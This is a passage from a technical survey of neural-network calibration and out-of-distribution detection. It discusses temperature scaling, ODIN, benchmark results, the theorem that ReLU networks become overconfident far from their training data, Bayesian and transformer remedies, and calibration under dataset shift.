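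On a CIFAR-10 network, with cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) as the unfamiliar images, ODIN reduced the FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Both the temperature and the change to the image contributed, but the temperature accounted for most of the reduction. When the researchers tuned the settings on cropped pictures of scenes instead, the best settings were a temperature of 1,000 and no change to the image, which gave an FPR@95 of 6.6% on the Tiny ImageNet pictures. On a second network, the temperature alone reduced the rate from 38.9% to 27.1%, and the full method reduced it to 23.4%.

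A temperature of 1,000 is useless for calibration. If the largest logit of a ten-class network exceeds the others by 10 on average, the network's confidence at that temperature is about 0.101, barely above the minimum of 0.1. The CIFAR-10 network was right about 95% of the time, so it would be underconfident by roughly 85 percentage points. Inputs can still be ranked by confidence because the ranking depends on differences in the third or fourth decimal place.

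The two temperatures also come from different data. Calibration uses labelled familiar images, whereas ODIN's search covered ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and used 1,000 images from the OOD dataset in question to find the settings with the lowest FPR@95. An engineer can apply both temperatures to the same network's logits, one to compute the probability that users see and the other to compute the detection score.

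Raising the temperature above about 100 hardly changed the results. The paper proves that the detection error converges to a constant as $T$ grows, because the ranking of inputs converges to the ranking given by $U_1$, the top logit minus the average of the others. At that point the score no longer has anything to do with probability, and one could compute it without a softmax function.

On the hardest pair of datasets, which splits CIFAR-100 into 80 and 20 classes, the search left the temperature at 1. For one network, the FPR@95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and all of that drop came from changing the images.

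### What the calibrating temperature gains

ODIN uses a temperature chosen for detection. As part of a comparison of about 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues measured whether the ordinary calibrating temperature helps with detection.

The benchmark is designed to avoid some faults in earlier tests. Researchers had tuned the settings of some methods, including ODIN, on images from the same OOD datasets they used for testing, so the benchmark provides separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. It also leaves out two datasets from ODIN's original evaluation, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of a collection of scenes, because visible artefacts from the resizing make them trivial to detect.

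Each familiar dataset is paired with two groups of new-class images, "near" and "far" OOD. For CIFAR-10, near images show objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and far images show digits, textures or scenery. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that kind of split, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. The table gives AUROC in percent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version.

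| Familiar data | OOD group | Plain confidence | Temperature-scaled | Gain | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03 | 88.09 | 0.06 | 82.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73 | 90.97 | 0.24 | 87.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27 | 80.90 | 0.63 | 79.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.76 | 78.74 | 0.98 | 79.28 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.34 | 83.69 | 0.35 | 80.27 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.13 | 90.82 | 0.69 | 91.71 |
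| ImageNet-1K | near | 76.02 | 77.14 | 1.12 | 74.75 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 85.23 | 87.56 | 2.33 | 89.47 |

Temperature scaling helped slightly in all eight rows. On CIFAR-10, the gains are smaller than the spread between three training runs, which was 0.25 to 0.52 points. The gains may vary less between runs than the scores do, because the scores with and without scaling came from the same networks, but a gain of 0.06 points would make no difference to anyone using the detector.

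The gain was smallest with ten classes and largest with 1,000. This fits the mathematics, since the gain must be zero with two classes and more classes leave more room for uneven gaps. But ImageNet-200 gained less than CIFAR-100 despite having more classes, and the networks also differ in other ways.

On the far group for ImageNet-1K, where temperature scaling helps most, plain confidence puts 14.8% of pairs in the wrong order, and temperature scaling corrects only about a sixth of them. ASH, a detector that removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing its score, corrects about 70%, reaching an AUROC of 95.74%. But ASH scored only 75.27% on the near group for CIFAR-10, far below plain confidence, and no method was best in every case. ODIN was also worse than plain confidence on both CIFAR-10 groups, in contrast to its original results.

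The figures date from 2023 and the networks are older designs, mostly ResNets, but researchers still use the benchmark. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, report the same baseline for plain confidence on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Their own method uses a temperature, but during training. They show the network extra images from outside its classes and train it towards its own predictions on those images, softened by a learned temperature.

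On the near group for CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC to 95.64%. An older method that trains the network to spread its probability evenly over such images had already reached 94.82%, so most of the improvement over 88.03% comes from training on outside images. After training, Wan and colleagues don't apply the learned temperature to the outputs.

### Does more uncertainty mean better detection?

Qian and colleagues view temperature scaling more favourably. They argue that it helps detection by making every prediction more uniform, in a sense they call homogenization. One set of probabilities is more homogeneous than another if some cutoff divides the classes so that those above it lose probability, those at or below it lose none, and every class in the upper group remains more probable than every class in the lower group.

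For example, input A has probabilities of 0.731, 0.269 and 0.0002 at $T = 1$, and 0.615, 0.373 and 0.011 at $T = 2$. The top class loses probability to the other two, but the gap between the second and third classes grows. The definition needs a cutoff because not every difference shrinks.

Qian and colleagues prove that homogenization never lowers entropy or raises confidence. They also prove that any map is homogenizing if it keeps the logits in order and doesn't widen any gap between them. Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 satisfies both conditions, so it raises the predictive entropy of every input unless its logits are already equal.

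One study tested temperature scaling on five CIFAR-100 networks, repeating each experiment over 20 random splits of the data. The unfamiliar images were house numbers and photographs of classrooms, and the score was entropy. Temperature scaling improved the AUROC of all five networks, though this improvement was much smaller than the one in calibration. Entropy gave a higher AUROC than confidence, probably because it uses all 100 probabilities instead of only the largest.

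Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same slope, $1/T$. Qian and colleagues also tried curves, whose slope at logit $z$ is

$$g'(z) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{a(z-b)}}.$$

The slope is close to $c$ for logits far below $b$ and falls towards zero above it, so the curve shrinks the gaps between the highest logits. The validation data determine $a$ and $b$, and three versions differ in how they set $c$. SP-TS first fits an ordinary temperature and fixes $c = 1/T$, so it shrinks every gap at least as much as temperature scaling does. SP-1 fixes $c = 1$, which guarantees only that no gap widens. SP-U fits $c$ freely and can widen gaps.

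SP-TS, SP-1 and SP-U all had a lower ECE than temperature scaling, by similar amounts, but their AUROCs were quite different. SP-TS matched temperature scaling, SP-1 was clearly worse, and SP-U was worse still. On one network, SP-U detected unfamiliar images less well than the uncorrected network did. When Qian and colleagues gave the curves extra parameters, the ECE fell a little further and SP-U's AUROC dropped by much more. A map fitted in the usual way on the usual data can therefore improve calibration on familiar images while worsening detection of unfamiliar ones.

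These results support homogenization as a safeguard. A flexible map that can widen gaps may damage detection, and limiting the map's slope prevents some of that damage. The results are weaker evidence that extra uncertainty itself improves detection. Temperature scaling raised the entropy of the classroom photographs by between 0.40 and 1.13. SP-TS raised it by a further 0.01 to 0.02, and the AUROC stayed the same. Qian and colleagues conclude that the additional entropy did not separate any more unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

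The guarantee of higher entropy also applies to familiar images. Detection improves only when an unfamiliar image's entropy overtakes that of a familiar one, and raising both does not ensure this. With two classes, for example, every temperature above 1 makes every prediction more uniform, but the AUROC does not change.

### New classes and the network's own mistakes

So far the detector's job has been to flag inputs from new classes. It could instead be to flag any input that the network gets wrong, including familiar ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call these tasks new-class detection and failure detection. If the network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", new-class detection should accept the photograph because dogs are a known class, but failure detection should flag it. Both should flag a photograph of something outside the known classes.

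To compare the tasks, Yang and colleagues needed new-class images that differ from ImageNet-1K in content but not in style. They took candidates from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. They removed classes that overlap with known ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed pairs of classes that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violins and violas, and all living things, because the labels for animals and plants are inconsistent. After about 26 hours of manual selection and checking, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

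They tested nine detection scores on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for three of these scores. OpenImage-O is an older set of images from new classes, taken from a different source, and is one of the three datasets used to calculate ASH's high result in the OpenOOD comparison.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
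| Plain confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

ASH's lead of 5.5 points on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beats plain confidence by even one point. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new classes may therefore reflect differences in how people collected the images. Plain confidence was the best of the nine scores at detecting failures.

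The largest logit is slightly better than confidence at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures, although both tasks involve flagging the same new-class images. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to the familiar images. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically, but the largest logit ranked misclassified familiar images higher than confidence did. Accepting those images is correct in new-class detection but a mistake in failure detection.

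Raising the temperature probably involves a similar trade-off. Suppose input A is a dog and its logits are 8 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The close runner-up is a good sign that the answer may be wrong, and at $T = 1$ it keeps the confidence low. At $T = 2$ the distant third class puts A's confidence above B's. This helps if B is from a new class and the aim is only to flag new classes, but it also makes the detector more likely to accept a misclassified input. Yang and colleagues did not test temperature-scaled confidence, so the size of this effect in real networks is an open question. At very high temperatures, though, the score ranks inputs by the top logit minus the average of the others, which is closely related to the largest logit.

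Calibration helps engineers choose a confidence threshold for catching errors on familiar inputs, a benefit that AUROC doesn't measure. If confidence is calibrated, an engineer who can tolerate a 20% risk of error on any single answer can set the threshold at 0.8. This doesn't work for inputs from new classes, because the model's answer is always wrong.

The two tasks differ even more when inputs are shifted. Yang and colleagues also counted sketches of the known classes as familiar, and tested whether each score ranked them above the new-class photographs. Plain confidence had an AUROC of only 46.4%, slightly worse than chance, and the other eight scores did worse. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-1K test, adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the familiar side also lowered the AUROC of plain confidence, from 76.0% to 60.8% on the near group.

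The same confidence scores on the same sketches and photographs reached 76.8% when judged on failure detection. Networks misclassify many sketches, and low confidence is appropriate for those.

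## Why networks can be most confident far from their training data

When Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one variable in a hospital record by up to 1,000, some networks became more confident than they were on real records. A theorem about ReLU networks explains why this can happen. These networks consist of linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

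The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as the usual kinds of pooling, so it applies to most of the image classifiers in the experiments so far. Many of them also use batch normalisation, but this makes no difference because in a trained network it only scales and shifts its inputs by fixed amounts.

### From a ray to full confidence

For any given input, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with one hidden layer then has the logits

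$$z(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = Vx + a,$$

where $V = W_2 D W_1$ and $a = W_2 D b_1 + b_2$. While the on-off pattern stays the same, $V$ and $a$ are constant, so the logits are an affine function of the input (a linear map plus a constant). Extra layers add more matrices to the product, but the result is still affine.

A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns. The input space therefore splits into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

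Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves along a ray, a straight line away from the origin. It can't leave a region and come back later, because the region would then have to contain the segment in between. With finitely many regions to cross, the ray must end in one that it never leaves. In that region, if $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

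$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so every exponential in the confidence formula shrinks to zero:

$$c(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1.$$

The proof requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If the two classes with the fastest-growing logits had the same row, the gap between them would stay constant and the confidence would level off below 1. When the rows differ, two logits can grow at the same rate only for exceptional inputs, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input. The condition fails where all the units in a layer are off, because the logits are then constant. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and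 think it hardly conceivable that a normally trained network would violate it in every region that extends to infinity.

They also took images of random noise and found the smallest number each had to be multiplied by for the network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

### What a temperature changes

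Temperature scaling divides every gap between logits by $T$. A gap that grows without limit still grows without limit when divided by a constant, so the confidence approaches 1 at every temperature.

Consider two classes whose logit gap grows by 2 per unit of distance from the origin. At distance $r$ the confidence is $\sigma(2r/T)$, which reaches 0.99 when

$$\frac{2r}{T} = \log 99 \approx 4.6, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 2.3\,T.$$

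With $T = 1$ the network reaches 99% confidence at 2.3 units, and with $T = 2$ it does so at 4.6.

| Distance | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ | $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 4.6 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.99 |

Suppose the familiar inputs lie 1 unit from the origin and the network classifies 73% of them correctly. Fitting the temperature gives $T = 2$, which calibrates the network perfectly on these inputs, but the scaled network still gives 99% confidence for an input 4.6 units from the origin.

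*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) reports how temperature scaling affects networks that distinguish two similar classes. For the CIFAR-10 pair, it lowered average confidence from 96.3% to 90.5% on familiar photographs, but only from 98.9% to 97.6% on random noise multiplied by 100. The AUROC for separating photographs from noise by confidence was 11.3% both before and after scaling, so the networks were usually more confident about the noise.

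Temperature scaling cannot identify such inputs, and neither can any other map that gives larger logit gaps higher confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that works on the classifier's output can identify them, but this is too strong. The logit gap eventually exceeds any in the validation data, and a detector could treat a gap that large as suspicious. The term that Azizmalayeri and colleagues added for extreme activations works similarly. They prove that if confidence approaches 1 as a variable grows, at least one activation feeding the last linear layer must grow without limit.

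### A classifier whose confidence falls with distance

The softmax function doesn't make high confidence far from the data inevitable. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the $N$ training inputs $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \beta_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Each training input contributes a bump, whose height $\beta_{kl}$ is learned during training and whose width depends on $\gamma$. Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about $1/K$.

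Hein and colleagues also prove how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training input, and let $B$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |\beta_{kl} - \beta_{jl}|$ for any two classes $k$ and $j$. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{B}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}.$$

For example, with ten classes, $\gamma = 1$, $B = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the right side is about 7.0, so every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 for inputs more than 2.6 units from the nearest training input. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't change this limit either. The two kinds of network behave differently because of their architecture, which post-hoc correction doesn't change.

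### Entropy and ensembles

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the theorem from confidence to several other measures of uncertainty. They scale a single feature, such as a patient's heart rate, rather than the whole input. The input again moves along a straight line and ends in one region.

If the matrix $V$ for that region has no zero entries, the feature affects every logit. All the logits go to plus or minus infinity, and the probabilities approach fixed values. If the feature also affects each logit at a different rate, the probability of one class approaches 1. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it levels off too.

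The same holds for a deep ensemble if every network in it meets the assumption. Each network's probabilities converge, and so do the average prediction, its entropy, the variance between networks and the mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree.

Uncertainty can be fixed without being low, however. Suppose an ensemble has five two-class networks, and each becomes certain of its answer far from the data. If all five choose the same class, the averaged confidence is 1. If one chooses the other class, the averaged confidence stays at 0.80, which may be low enough for a detector to flag the input. So although the theorem shows that uncertainty stops responding to distance, an ensemble may still detect distant inputs.

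Ulmer and Cinà found signs of this on a toy dataset with two features. An ordinary ensemble had large regions of constant uncertainty stretching away from the data. These were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, which pulls each network towards its own random set of weights and so keeps the networks more diverse. The assumption about zero entries can also fail, for example when a boundary between classes runs parallel to one of the axes. In one of their plots, about 6% of the points had a matrix with at least one zero entry.

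This problem had already appeared in medical data. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models on two collections of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated the test with 100 different features. For most models, the AUROC for telling altered records from real ones fell well below 50% as the factor rose. Neither temperature scaling nor an ordinary ensemble prevented this.

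The exceptions included an autoencoder and a form of principal component analysis, which did well but model the inputs rather than the labels. The anchored ensemble also did well, and it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks. Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution over the network's weights, did well at detection too, but it predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of 61% to 63% compared with about 84% for an ordinary network. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its success at detection came from underfitting.

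### Unfamiliar inputs that are not far away

The theorem is most relevant where inputs have no natural limit. A laboratory result entered in the wrong unit, for example, may be 1,000 times too large. But scaled pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image can't lie arbitrarily far along a ray, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images.

Multiplying noise images can still produce overconfidence when pixel values are kept within the permitted range. After the multiplied images were clipped to the range from 0 to 1, each of the four networks assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them. At 8.1, the median multiplier for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values in a uniform noise image to the maximum, so these images are mostly white with dark specks.

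Photographs of house numbers have ordinary pixel values, and networks are usually less confident on them than on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues tested the same ten-class CIFAR-10 network on ordinary photographs, including scenes from the LSUN collection, and on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000. All figures are percentages.

| Inputs | Confidence, plain | Confidence, temperature-scaled | AUROC, plain | AUROC, temperature-scaled |
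|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 97.1 | 95.4 | – | – |
| House numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| LSUN scenes | 74.5 | 66.9 | 91.9 | 92.2 |
| Noise × 2,000 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 10.9 | 10.0 |

The network separates house numbers from familiar photographs quite well but gets the noise almost entirely wrong. The theorem explains the mistakes on noise but not the remaining mistakes on house numbers, because those images are no further out along a ray than the familiar photographs.

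The patient data show the same distinction. Ulmer and colleagues held out groups of real patients defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission, then tested whether any method trained on the remaining patients could recognise these groups as unfamiliar. The methods recognised almost none of them except newborns, whose records differed most from the training data. Even the autoencoder and the principal component analysis, which had both detected the multiplied features, failed on the other groups. Those groups seem to be scattered among the training patients, so a network that became suitably uncertain far from its training data would still miss them.

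### Training on noise

One response is to train the network to be uncertain away from the training data. Hein and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of every training batch with noise images made from random pixels or shuffled training images, both smoothed to give them some structure. On these images, the training objective penalises the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is smallest when each of the $K$ classes gets probability $1/K$.

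Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) looks near each noise image for the image that gets the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, and penalises the confidence there. This lowers confidence on images that training on plain noise misses. On noise images altered to maximise confidence, the CIFAR-10 network trained with CEDA still had an average confidence of 98.5%, compared with 11.2% for the one trained with ACET.

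Neither method made the CIFAR-10 network less accurate. The average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 33% with CEDA and 26% with ACET, and the AUROC rose from 85% to about 98% with both. But on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images, the confidence stayed at 76% and the AUROC didn't improve. Training on noise can evidently lower a network's confidence on some real images, but not on those that most resemble its training data.

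The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. With ACET, the median multiplier needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) makes the more general point that training on OOD inputs can't by itself guarantee low confidence far from the training data. It proposes a different model, CCU, whose confidence is close to uniform there.

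### Uncertainty about the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues leave the trained network in place but treat its weights as uncertain. In the simplest version, only the last layer's weights are uncertain, and they follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For two classes, let $\phi(x)$ be the activations that enter the last layer. The logit gap then has mean $m = \mu\cdot\phi(x)$ and variance $v = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)$. Averaging the predicted probability over the possible weights gives approximately

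$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

The denominator acts like a temperature that depends on the input. Far out along a ray, the activations grow in proportion to distance, so the mean and standard deviation of the gap do too. Their ratio approaches a constant, so the confidence levels off below 1.

In the earlier example, the gap grew by 2 per unit of distance. Suppose that this slope is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2. At a great distance, nearly every possible network gives one class close to 100% confidence, but about 16% of them have a negative slope and predict the other class. The average confidence therefore approaches 84% (83% by the approximate formula), whereas the confidence of the original single network would still approach 100% at any fixed temperature.

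The theorem for two classes bounds the confidence at infinity by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. The bound is always below 1, but it can be too close to 1 to be useful. If $\lVert\mu\rVert$ is 10 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.01, for example, the sigmoid's argument is about 160.

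Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which centres the distribution on the trained weights and estimates its spread from the curvature of the training objective. The method needs no retraining, and with two classes the formula above never changes the predicted class. On the ten-class CIFAR-10 network, it reduced average confidence on the multiplied noise from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUROC to 100%. On house numbers, where distance was not the main problem, the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

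Three details make these results less impressive. The researchers chose the width of the prior distribution partly by how uncertain it made the network on uniform noise, and they tested the method on a scaled version of the same kind of noise. The method also lowered confidence on familiar images, to an average of 76.4% on the two-class CIFAR-10 task, compared with 90.5% after temperature scaling, so the network was probably underconfident. Finally, the last-layer version failed on the ten-class network trained on handwritten digits, leaving it 99.9% confident on the noise. Treating all the layers as uncertain reduced that to 55.6% with the most successful approximation.

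Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, strengthen the guarantee by adding a random function with mean zero, whose variance is negligible near the data but grows as the cube of the distance. Without it, the confidence levels off above $1/K$ because the variance grows only as the square of the distance. The mean gap still grows in proportion to distance $r$, but the standard deviation now grows as $r^{1.5}$, so their ratio shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches $1/K$ for any number of classes. An engineer can add the function to an existing Bayesian network without retraining it.

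### Transformers and layer normalisation

The original theorem doesn't cover transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent image classifiers. Their attention layers multiply activations by weights that depend on the input, so the logits are not affine on each region. Transformers also usually replace ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU. GELU behaves like ReLU for large inputs, but Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to it.

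Experiments suggest that transformers are less prone to this kind of overconfidence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied one feature in the eICU collection of intensive-care records by 10, 100 and 1,000, and tried to detect the change from the model's confidence alone. As the factor increased, the AUROC fell from 47.9% to 30.6% to 13.2% for a residual network, but rose from 51.7% to 56.1% to 71.7% for a transformer. A detector based on distances between internal features still did better on the same transformer, reaching 90.7%.

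Layer normalisation may be part of the reason. It shifts and rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. If no connection bypasses it, the later layers receive only activations of limited size. The logits of a trained network are then also bounded, and its confidence can't approach 1 along a ray.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a related result about infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error, a loss normally used for predicting numbers rather than classes. A single layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. The bound covers almost all popular activation functions, and a version of it covers other architectures,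 including those with attention, if they begin with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. But the bound depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights fit the training data equally well and give arbitrarily large outputs despite the normalisation.

A network with bounded logits can still be far too confident. If the limit on the logit gap is 20, a two-class network can reach a confidence of 0.999999998. If a network applies layer normalisation directly after a linear layer with no bias term, multiplying an image by 1,000 multiplies the activations by 1,000, and the normalisation cancels this almost exactly. The network therefore gives the multiplied image almost the same confidence as the original, even though it is much farther from the training data.

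Another approach limits how fast a transformer's output can change as its input changes. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does this by modifying the attention layers. Such a limit can slow the growth of confidence but can't stop it by itself. In the two-class example above, the gap changes by only 2 per unit of distance, which already satisfies such a limit, but confidence still approaches 1.

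These results show that the proof for ReLU networks doesn't carry over to transformers and that normalisation can bound their outputs, but not that a transformer's confidence must fall to $1/K$ far from its data. Using a transformer also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) trained networks on intensive-care patients over 70 and treated younger patients as OOD. Every detector they tried performed close to chance, both with a transformer and with the older architectures.

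## What happens to calibration when the inputs shift

Shifted inputs still have a correct label, so researchers can measure calibration on them directly. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of calibration on shifted inputs. They asked whether a network calibrated on ordinary test data stays calibrated as the data change, and which methods best keep confidence in line with accuracy.

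### Eighty distorted test sets

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested temperature scaling on a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. The test images were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set. The temperature was fitted once, on undistorted validation images, and used for all 80.

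The comparison covered seven methods: the plain network, temperature scaling, a deep ensemble of ten networks, dropout, variational inference, and two methods that applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer. Dropout switches off random units and averages the predictions over many passes. Variational inference learns a distribution over the network's weights. The table gives the ECE for four of the seven methods. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the 80 shifted test sets exceeded.

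| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling was better than no correction in every column, but it helped less where the shift harmed calibration more. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median calibration error by 61% and the upper quartile by 38%. On ImageNet the reductions were 29% and 21%. After scaling, confidence and accuracy still differed by at least 18 percentage points on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets.

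The ensemble did much better at the upper quartile, probably because its members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers their average confidence. Its size doesn't seem to be the reason, since Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters and found them no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong shift. Five networks were enough for most of the ensemble's advantage.

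On images of house numbers, temperature scaling gave the CIFAR-10 networks' predictions the highest entropy of all the methods. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of predictions on familiar photographs, so this doesn't show that scaling detects new classes better. The increase can also be small. With a text classifier trained on ten newsgroup topics, scaling hardly raised the entropy of predictions on posts about ten other topics.

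On one dataset, temperature scaling made calibration worse. The task was to predict whether someone would click on an online advertisement, using 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To simulate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced each categorical value with a random one at a fixed probability, and varied that probability. Scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 and also raised both quartiles. The Brier score got slightly worse too, from 0.385 to 0.391, so the harm is not just due to how the ECE groups predictions. The ensemble had the best median Brier score, but its median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the plain network's.

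### Newer image models start out underconfident

The image networks of 2019 were overconfident on familiar data, and shift made them more overconfident. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues repeated the test on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet, using three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, from 2022 and 2023) and three older ones (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). Nineteen kinds of corruption, each at five severities, produced 95 of these versions. The other two were ImageNet-V2, 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A, 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them.

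Temperature scaling largely corrected the newer models' underconfidence on familiar images. It reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021.

Without any correction, the newer models became better calibrated as the corruption got stronger, even though they made more mistakes. Corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, which widens the gap between the two in an overconfident model but first closes it in an underconfident one. On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, the ECE likewise fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

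Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the shift. At the two lowest severities, scaling still improved the newer models' calibration. At the two highest, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and the three other post-hoc methods tested also left EVA worse calibrated than no correction did. Scaling also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, so the harm doesn't require badly damaged images. Scaling improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

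Even when correction made the newer models' calibration worse, they had a lower ECE under severe shift than the older models, so these results are not a reason to prefer the older ones. Isotonic regression and splines, the more flexible methods, worked best on familiar images, but their lead shrank as the shift grew. For the Vision Transformer at the highest severity, temperature scaling beat both.

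It's also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images in 15 ways. On these images, the ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to how the models were trained, particularly to extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than to their architecture, but they did not vary the training to check this. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't assume that a ConvNeXt model will be underconfident on a new task.

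### Why the same correction can help or harm

A two-class example shows how this works. Suppose a network gives familiar inputs a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time. The temperature that corrects this is

$$T = \frac{\log(0.80/0.20)}{\log(0.90/0.10)} = \frac{1.39}{2.20} \approx 0.63.$$

Now the inputs shift. Confidence drops slightly, to 0.76, and accuracy drops to 75%. The uncorrected network is almost perfectly calibrated on these inputs. But the engineer has already installed the temperature of 0.63, which turns 0.76 into

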